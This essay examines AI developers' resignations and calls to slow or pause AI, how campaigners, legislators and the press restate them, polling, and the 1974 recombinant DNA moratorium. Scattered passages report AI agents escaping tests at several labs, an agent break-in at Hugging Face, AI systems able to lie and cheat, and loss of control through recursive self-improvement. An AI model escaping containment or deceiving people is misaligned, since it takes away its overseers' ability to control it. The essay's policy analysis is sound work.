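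Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022, including forecasts of AI progress, and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the policy in May, OpenAI dropped it and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

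That June he helped organise an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. They mentioned several risks, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

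- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories asked for openness, and companies could have granted everything they asked for without delaying a training run. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, evidently because they thought speaking openly could harm them.

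Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years before leaving in late 2024. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said that no lab had solved alignment. He hoped the labs would be candid about the safety rules they needed, which is closer to asking for openness than asking for a halt.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026. Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He gave up a senior job, but the quoted passages don't ask for a halt or more openness, and anyone who cites him as a developer who expects AI to kill everyone is reading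 a good deal into them.

### How much a resignation adds

People tend to take a resignation more seriously than a signature because the person resigning gives up more. An employee could sign the July statement alongside the company's chief scientist and keep their job. Coxon gave up his salary and, he told Mills, left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. TechSpot dates his move to Anthropic to July, which would mean he stayed about two months. Either way, he gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the industry.

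Leaving can also free people to speak, as it did for Hinton, though Kokotajlo's case shows that a contract can still restrict what they say afterwards. Hubinger spoke bluntly without leaving Anthropic. His reply may be more useful than Coxon's testimony in one respect, since he works on alignment and still sees what the company is doing, while Coxon had been there only briefly and in a different job.

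What people do next can make their motives less clear. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon founded a competing company. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts attract more readers when the public is alarmed, and a former employee with a book to sell would also benefit from that alarm. Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he has talked of moving into independent commentary or perhaps auditing AI companies. None of this is strong evidence of bad faith, because people who sincerely feared AI would also look for work that might make it safer. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 for more theoretical research and returned in September 2026 to join its board and safety committee, while still warning that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence.

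The size of a warning's audience doesn't show whether the warning is true. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, yet Lichtenberg found Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more willing to listen, and that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible.

Selection is a more serious problem. Researchers who think the risk is small have no reason to resign over it or to publish a letter about staying. If a company employed a thousand researchers and five of them were terrified, the public might hear only from those five. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) does report that a former colleague called Coxon a "normal researcher" with fairly typical views about risk. Coxon himself said that he talked to many colleagues before leaving and that they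 broadly agreed about the danger. He thought they stayed because they believed the race would happen anyway and wanted to make their own part of it as safe as they could. But he presumably chose whom to talk to, and the colleagues who replied in public were volunteers. Finding out how common their fears are would take a survey that included researchers who haven't spoken publicly.

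## How campaigners, lawmakers and the press use the calls

Coxon's resignation became a political issue within a day. On 9 September 2026, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported that critics were attacking Congress for ignoring existential warnings from AI insiders. Campaigners, politicians and journalists have used developers' words in this way since 2023. Some quote the developers accurately and add their own demands, while others attribute to them demands they never made.

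### Campaigners

Later that month Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, welcoming the week's calls for pacing but urging governments to go much further. He said they should license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

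Aguirre used the company heads' calls as a sign that opinion was moving his way, but he did not claim that they supported his demands. He based those mostly on the summer's accidents, which he described less carefully, writing that the companies "have already lost control of their products". Agents did escape from tests, but people could still intervene, so this was not loss of control in the sense that the catastrophe claim requires.

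ControlAI, a British campaign group, relies on the one-sentence warning of May 2023. It drafted a statement for politicians, which more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. The signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and then call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The company heads signed the 2023 warning, but ControlAI added the call for regulation, and a careful reader can tell the two apart.

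A PauseAI flyer quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres saying in 2023 that AI developers were sounding alarm bells. He was right, but the heads of the leading labs had not asked for a pause. Someone who reads the quote on the flyer will probably assume that they had.

Yudkowsky and Soares use developers' statements more narrowly. Their book's website quotes Hassabis's remark about an intelligence explosion to show that companies are aiming for superintelligence. A company head is very well placed to know what the company is trying to build, but not necessarily whether the result would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on their own arguments for that claim.

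### Sanders quotes the industry

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has used developers' statements more than any other member of the US Congress. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, he promised to let the owners and leaders of the AI industry speak "in their own words" (Congressional Record, 2026). He quoted Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Amodei's description of AI as a general substitute for human labour.

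These quotations are all about work. When Sanders turned to the danger that people might lose control of AI, he cited Hinton, who had left Google almost three years earlier. He added that the experts who make AI admit they do not fully understand how it reaches decisions. That admission is true and important, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction of extinction.

Sanders conceded that the industry's leaders might be exaggerating, but he thought people should listen to them carefully. He also argued that they were investing to increase their own wealth and power.

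A month later he introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. A draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings, the passages in which legislators give their reasons for a law. According to one finding, leading experts and the heads of the major AI companies "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses" to keep humanity safe. The evidence listed underneath is weaker:

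- Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too.
- Amodei said that year that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.
- Musk said in 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.
- Altman wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination".

Hassabis and Amodei said what they would do if others acted, and Altman did not mention a pause. Of the four, only Musk had asked for a pause, by signing the March 2023 letter, which the draft also quotes. To Sanders's credit, the draft keeps the conditions that Hassabis and Amodei attached, so readers who go past the summary can see the problem.

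None of them had asked for a halt to construction, either. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would bar builders from starting or continuing work on AI data centres until Congress had passed a long list of laws. Among other things, these would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, make the industry share its wealth, and ensure that new data centres created union jobs and did not raise household electricity bills. Construction would stop, but developers could go on training models in existing data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, nonetheless described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

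By August, Sanders was using the companies' own promises to argue for a pause. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and told them to "stand by your word. Pause AI development", Common Dreams reported. His office later listed the promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely and they lacked safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its protections.

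People can accept this argument without believing the developers' predictions. A company that promises to stop under certain conditions should stop when those conditions are met, whatever it privately expects. The dispute is then over whether they have been met. Sanders said AI had reached a critical threshold, and pointed out that the head of the CIA had compared AI models to nuclear weapons. That comparison does not show that any company's own condition has been met. The summer's accidents are better evidence. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar escapes.

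Anthropic had already weakened one of the promises Sanders was holding it to. In February, the company dropped its pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI when competitors were close to matching it, according to Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026). This hurts Sanders's case against Anthropic in particular but helps his broader one, because a promise that a company can rewrite gives the public little protection.

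### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their most ambitious bill on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. In between, Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators. The planned speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of the three worked for a frontier developer.

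The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent other countries from building superintelligence.

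The ban is stricter than the one the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025, which could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. It may also apply much sooner. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do this, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The institute meant AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. A model that only equals people at programming, mathematics and law might count as matching them across a broad range of tasks, so much would depend on how officials and courts interpret that phrase.

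The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI could already lie and cheat, so by his account some existing systems have one of these characteristics. Casar said that he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the drafters would need to define deception quite narrowly to avoid such a pause.

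Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes two developers who support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He said a ban would be a positive change for the foreseeable future.

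These endorsements are stronger evidence of support for a ban than anything in the data centre bill. Both men build AI or work on its safety at a leading company, and both were commenting on this bill, so their position on it is clear. Although they supported the same law, Cerón Uribe described a gamble and Scholz a probable disaster. Two named employees are still very few, even if others signed on with them.

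Sanders himself relied more on statements by the industry's leaders. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", he told reporters, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Axios noted that he also cited the Hugging Face attack in his announcement. The companies had admitted to temporarily losing control of particular agents. Sanders's phrase suggests a broader, ongoing loss of control, which makes the admission sound closer to the claim of catastrophic risk than it was.

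The leaders' calls for a slower pace also did not mean that they wanted this law. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. In his September essay, Amodei ruled out halting training. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

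The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that Sanders will bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Sanders argued for the bill again in a speech on 2 December, in which he called AI a national emergency.

Sanders gave his most careful version of the argument in that speech. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that he quoted researchers and company heads, called some of them the industry's "godfathers", and admitted that he was not an expert. He acknowledged that their fears might be misplaced, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". He argued that every state would close a restaurant that made its customers ill, yet Congress lets companies build a product that leading experts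 say could wipe out humanity.

Sanders's argument here requires only that the risk be large enough to justify the precaution, even if the experts turn out to be wrong. That several well-informed people take the danger seriously is some evidence that the risk is that large. But the benefits of a precaution must also outweigh its drawbacks, and the developers he quotes disagree about whether they do in this case. Many of them think a slower pace or outside supervision would be enough.

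### Headlines beside the originals

Most people know a developer's essay only from a news headline and perhaps a paragraph or two underneath. In 2026, those headlines often changed the developer's request in one of three ways.

In June, Favaro and Clark asked only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. A CNN article published on a Philadelphia television station's website had a headline saying that Anthropic "calls for global freeze on development". The article itself was much closer to the original. *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (Isidore, 2026) reported that companies should consider slowing or pausing, and quoted Clark's comparison of AI development to a car with no brake pedal. "Surely at some point in the future we might want that option," Clark said.

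Dawn's coverage was misleading in the same way, but less so. It reported in its headline that Anthropic was urging labs to pause development, but in its first sentence that the company had asked them to "consider" a coordinated and verifiable pause. Even readers of the first sentence might not have realised that Anthropic wanted a way to check compliance in place before any pause.

*The Philadelphia Inquirer* handled the same story well. Its article, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, had a headline no longer than CNN's that still made clear the pause would come only "if risks grow". The article quoted the sentence about having the option and explained that labs would need to verify that their rivals had stopped. It also reported that OpenAI disagreed about who should decide, and wanted democratic governments to set the rules rather than companies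 acting alone.

Some news reports have described calls to slow AI development as calls to pause it. Amodei's essay of 12 September asked for a slower pace, not a halt. Three days later, a Reuters article reported that the heads of America's leading AI labs had come together "to call for a pause in the technology's development". BNN Bloomberg published the article as *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), with a web page title that asked why tech companies were "pausing new developments", as if they had already begun to do so. Roll Call began its account of the Sanders bill with "industry and government calls for a pause". Isaac, who covered the same statements by Amodei and his competitors, correctly wrote of slowing down.

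Confusion can also arise when a politician describes a ban as a slowdown. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Senator Sanders told the Associated Press, about a bill that would permanently ban one technology and stop work on another. The bill would stop work that Amodei wants to continue, but the two sound as though they want the same thing, partly because reporters call pacing a pause.

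Press coverage can turn a stated risk into a forecast. Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control", but also that it had not arrived and was not inevitable. CNN's headline was that AI "could soon escape human control". It kept the word "could" but left out the condition that full recursive self-improvement happens first, and it applied "soon" to the loss of control instead of to self-improvement.

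Something similar happened to Coxon's first post, which said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Reuters reported this statement about his colleagues' beliefs as Coxon warning that AI could kill us all by then. He does share the fear, so the report isn't badly wrong, but it replaces his first-hand account of what developers believe with a prediction. Reuters was more careful with Hubinger and kept both his probability and his ten-year period.

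People who quote a warning can easily leave out its conditions. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Giella quoted him in full, but without the words "fully unconstrained", his argument for limits on self-improvement would look like a prediction that people will lose control whatever they do.

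The changes also add up. Suppose a company says that AI might become dangerous if it starts to improve itself, and that the world should prepare a way to slow its development. A reporter who makes all three changes will write that the company expects disaster and demands a halt. A campaigner can then quote the reporter in good faith as proof that the people building AI want it stopped.

### What such messages do to opinion

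In 2023 Gebru and colleagues argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various risks.

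Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants worried much more about those harms than about extinction. Gebru and colleagues may still be right that a debate about extinction takes up politicians' time.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so they could attribute the extra concern to what people had read. This is good evidence that frightening headlines affect opinion at least briefly, but it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether more worried people would support a pause.

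It also leaves the developers' part in this unclear. A headline about extinction might alarm people just as much if it quoted someone outside the industry. To measure what a developer's name adds, researchers could show three groups the same warning, attributed to an AI company's chief executive, to a campaigner or to nobody. A similar experiment could measure the effect of the press's changes to developers' calls, by telling one group that Anthropic wants the option to slow down and another that it wants a global freeze.

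### What the polls asked

Poll results on restraining AI development depend a good deal on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults and released it with its October 2025 statement. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation.

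The 64% includes both people who would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety and people who would never allow it. The first position is close to the institute's statement, and only the second matches the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. "Until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with because it leaves out the possible downsides of waiting and who would judge the proof. The institute also had an interest in the result. Still, even a question worded much less favourably to the institute would probably not have produced a majority for racing ahead, which only 5% supported.

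Earlier polls suggest that the wording of the question affects how many people support a pause. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had asked about a pause in several other ways and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its own more neutral wording might explain the difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, but someone who wanted to claim a large majority could choose the wording that drew more support.

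Newer figures are harder to apply to a pause. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" has no agreed meaning, so one person might use it for a 1% chance and another for 30%. She also cites Gallup's finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, nearly half of them strongly.

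Sanders treats opposition to data centres as part of the case for his bill. In November voters passed 46 of 47 measures that restrict data centres, by Giella's count, and he called this "an unmistakable message" to Congress. But people who don't fear superintelligence may still vote against a data centre, for example because they expect higher electricity costs. His own March bill lists several such reasons.

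None of these polls can show whether the developers changed anyone's mind. Even if support for a pause rose after September 2026, the company heads' statements would be only one possible cause. Over the same months, people also heard about the Hugging Face break-in, AI-designed viruses and, in November, outages that disrupted banks and air travel. Their opinion of AI may also have depended more on their jobs or electricity bills than on what Amodei wrote.

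Public opinion may also influence politicians and developers. Politicians propose bans partly because voters are already worried, and a company head may find it easier to call for a slowdown when the public wants one. Lichtenberg similarly explained Coxon's huge audience by saying that people were already angry about data centres.

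## Does a call to slow down show a belief in catastrophe?

People who cite developers' calls as proof of danger usually leave some of their reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the argument from the builders' alarm has four premises:

1. AI developers have called for a halt to AI development.
2. They did so because they believe catastrophe is likely.
3. They are sincere.
4. They are well placed to know.

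The conclusion is that the catastrophe claim deserves belief.

Taken literally, the first premise is true of only a few developers. Some DeepMind researchers signed the 2023 pause letter, and two employees of leading companies publicly backed the Sanders and Casar bill. But the employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for tools to slow down later, and Amodei has ruled out a halt. Changing "a halt" to "a halt or a slowdown" would make the premise much more accurate, but it would also weaken the argument, because people need less fear to support a slowdown than to support a halt.

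Even a developer who asks for a complete halt may not expect a catastrophe. The request is good evidence of that expectation only if people who don't expect a catastrophe would rarely make it.

### How far a call should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for updating a belief is simplest in terms of odds:

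odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears that a developer has called for a slowdown, and she thinks such a call is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her odds rise to 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%, so she still thinks the danger is probably not real. For the call alone to bring her to 50%, she would have to think it 19 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

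If she thinks the developer would have been equally likely to make the call either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 5%.

Other motives for calling for a slowdown bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose the voter got her ratio of 2 by guessing that developers had a 60% chance of calling for a slowdown if the danger was real and a 30% chance if it was not. She then learns that many of them want time to defend against hackers, which they would want whether or not AI threatened human survival. She raises her guesses to 80% and 70%. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and the call now raises her estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 5% to only about 5.7%.

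These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ratio. She also cannot double her odds again for each signature on a petition, because colleagues who sign the same text may not have decided independently.

### The reasons developers give

The public comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, show that different worries can lead to the same request. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents could allow large-scale cyberattacks, since her group's tests had shown that they could find and exploit flaws in real software. She called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought the world might never need it, but wanted it to be ready.

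Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, added chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the list, along with loss of control. Amodei also named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in his November essay. Someone who fears biological weapons may have in mind an engineered disease that could kill most people, which overlaps with the catastrophe claim, or something much smaller, such as an attack on one city.

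Francesca Surraco of Anthropic worried about jobs, democratic institutions and the environment, and wanted binding regulation. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, listed concerns ranging from present-day discrimination to loss of control, including an "irreversible concentration of power". Luke Drago, of Thinking Machines, also worried about concentrated power, but thought that many proposals for a pause would make it worse by putting a few people in charge of AI. He signed because he expected that a mechanism invented during a crisis would be bad.

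Several signatories mainly wanted society to have time to adapt or to decide what it wanted. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI said that people had been working out how to govern human intelligence for longer than anyone can remember, and he wanted at least a chance to spend "any time at all" on governing AI. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted democratic processes to decide the pace of progress, and thought the public would need much more information from the companies to do this. Altman gave a similar reason on a podcast that month, when he said, according to Axios, that slowing down might be necessary to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

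Two of the commenters come close to saying that they do not expect a catastrophe. Jeremy Hadfield, who works at Anthropic, did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet, but thought it could be within a couple of years. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good. He signed because the risk of bad and even catastrophic outcomes was "high enough to be worth taking seriously".

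Dean Ball had dismissed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as vague. By July he was working at OpenAI, and he signed the employees' statement. He wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing AI down would be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent.

Most signatories left no comment, so the comments can't show how common each motive is. They do show that a developer can sign for reasons that would still apply if AI posed no threat to human survival, as many signatories of the 2023 pause letter did.

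### Acting on a 2% chance

Kratzer's position makes sense because people often take precautions against things they don't expect to happen. Most people who buy fire insurance think their house will probably not burn down.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people. She believes a one-year pause would lower this to 1.9% by giving safety researchers more time. Since 0.1% of 8 billion is 8 million, she expects the pause to save 8 million lives on average. She also thinks it would delay new medicines that would have saved 2 million. On these figures she should favour the pause, even though she is 98% sure that AI would not kill everyone without it.

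In general, if p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of catastrophe without a pause, p<sub>1</sub> is the chance with one, L is the loss in a catastrophe and C is the cost of pausing, then this way of reasoning favours a pause when

(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) × L > C

With the engineer's figures for L and C, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points.

The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of how much a pause would help. The engineer has no data to support the 0.1-point difference, and a small change in that guess can reverse the answer. Many people distrust such calculations because, when the possible loss is this large, even a tiny made-up benefit can seem to justify almost any precaution. But the example is only meant to show that a person can reasonably support a pause while thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

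Some developers do seem to reason roughly this way. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July statement but opposed stopping, and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" alongside superintelligent AI. McCoy thought coordination could make an enormous difference to "possible tail-risks", meaning improbable but very bad outcomes.

### High estimates without a halt

The same inequality explains why someone far more worried about catastrophe might oppose a pause. Suppose the engineer's colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%, but thinks a pause would bind only the careful companies and let a reckless one take the lead. If he expects this to raise the risk to 61%, then by his figures the pause would cause 80 million more deaths on average, even before counting the harm from any delay to medicines. He should oppose it, although he considers catastrophe thirty times as likely as she does.

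Hinton reasoned similarly in May 2023. He refused to call for a pause because he expected Chinese developers to carry on through it, but he still signed the warning about extinction. Anyone who judged his fear by that refusal would have badly underestimated it.

Mowshowitz, who is not a developer, predicted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (written as thezvi) that if superintelligence arrived without coordination, people would inevitably lose control and probably soon die. He had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Yet until the Hugging Face break-in, he would have opposed forcing every lab to slow down, because the means of doing so were poor and he thought it was too early. He wanted companies to put more resources into safety and governments to prepare for a later slowdown.

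Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but he did not call for a halt when he gave that figure. He and Hadfield had both signed the July statement, though Hadfield thought the current pace was not yet dangerous. Their signatures alone do not show how differently they described the danger.

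Amodei's reasoning also makes it hard to infer a probability of catastrophe from his request. He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he believes the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He opposed a pause in 2023 but asked for a slower pace in 2026, partly because he thought researchers could by then make good use of the time. Someone could change their mind about slowing down for that reason without changing their estimate of the danger.

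### The biologists' pause of 1974

Biologists asked for a pause in their own field half a century earlier, and their case is a useful test because some of them later explained what they had believed. Their example has also influenced the AI debate. The Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference, published principles for AI and later called for a temporary pause so that experts could write rules. Blue and Hogan (2024) compare this sequence with the biologists' approach.

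The biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe. In 1973 other researchers found a much easier way to combine DNA, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice.

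Berg and ten colleagues replied with an open letter, which the journal *Science* published on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for making toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

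They also urged scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. The deferral was to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review the question.

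This request was much more precise than most of the AI calls, since a biologist could tell from it which experiments to put off. In *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments*, an interview for the DNA Learning Center, Berg stressed that the committee had left scientists free to carry on with many other kinds of experiments.

The committee's main reason was that it knew little about the risks. Its members wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data. They feared that altered bacteria might spread among people and perhaps make cancer or other diseases more common, but they did not say how likely this was.

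*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, records Berg's recollection, decades later, that the committee's members had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. If his memory is right, leading scientists called for a halt to some of the most exciting work in their field while thinking that it was probably safe.

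His memory may not be entirely reliable. He was speaking about forty years later, after the experiments had turned out to be safe, and people can easily play down an old fear that came to nothing. But the committee's emphasis in 1974 on the lack of data fits his account fairly well.

### How the pause ended

The request annoyed many scientists, but they all observed it. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide what to do next. The mood was not especially gloomy. A participant named Capron recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that people were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

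Scientists at the Asilomar conference decided to resume most of the recombinant DNA research that had been paused. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by the organisers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), recommended matching the precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. For the safest work, scientists should wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. The riskiest would need air locks, showers on leaving and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from the most dangerous germs. The organisers wanted strict standards at first, which scientists could change as they learned more.

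The summary statement also gives ignorance as the reason for caution. It adds that few, if any, of the participants believed the method was free from any risk, which is a much weaker claim than saying they expected a disaster.

Some participants also had other reasons to accept rules. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be liable if their work harmed the public, and Berg told Grace that this changed the discussion dramatically. Many also expected the government to impose its own rules if scientists didn't write any. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, thought the attempt to avoid regulation looked self-serving.

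The NIH issued guidelines in July 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

Scientists have disagreed about whether the pause was a mistake. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and he voted against the organisers' statement at Asilomar. Berg defended the request in a 1977 television interview, quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*: "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." Grace argues that the safe outcome does not show whether the pause was a mistake, because an unlikely disaster can still justify a precaution. She adds that people who thought the risk was even smaller had made a better prediction.

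Berg's committee asked for a pause without predicting catastrophe, so Asilomar is a poor example of experts wrongly predicting one. It is also a counterexample to the idea that researchers call for a halt only when they think catastrophe is likely.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A counterexample shows that people who expect no harm can make such a call, but not that AI developers expect none. Berg recalled that his colleagues saw little or no risk, which is very different from Hubinger's estimate. The feared harms also differed, since the 1974 letter discusses the spread of disease, not human extinction.

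The biologists could stop much more easily than AI developers can. They asked each other to put off only particular experiments. The NIH also funded most recombinant DNA projects, so it could later withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. No single funder has that power over frontier AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that companies and officials feared losing the lead to China. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would work for disputes "beset with economic self-interest". He was writing about stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his doubt applies at least as well to AI. A developer who does not ask for a halt may therefore be just as worried as the biologists were, but less hopeful that anyone would comply.

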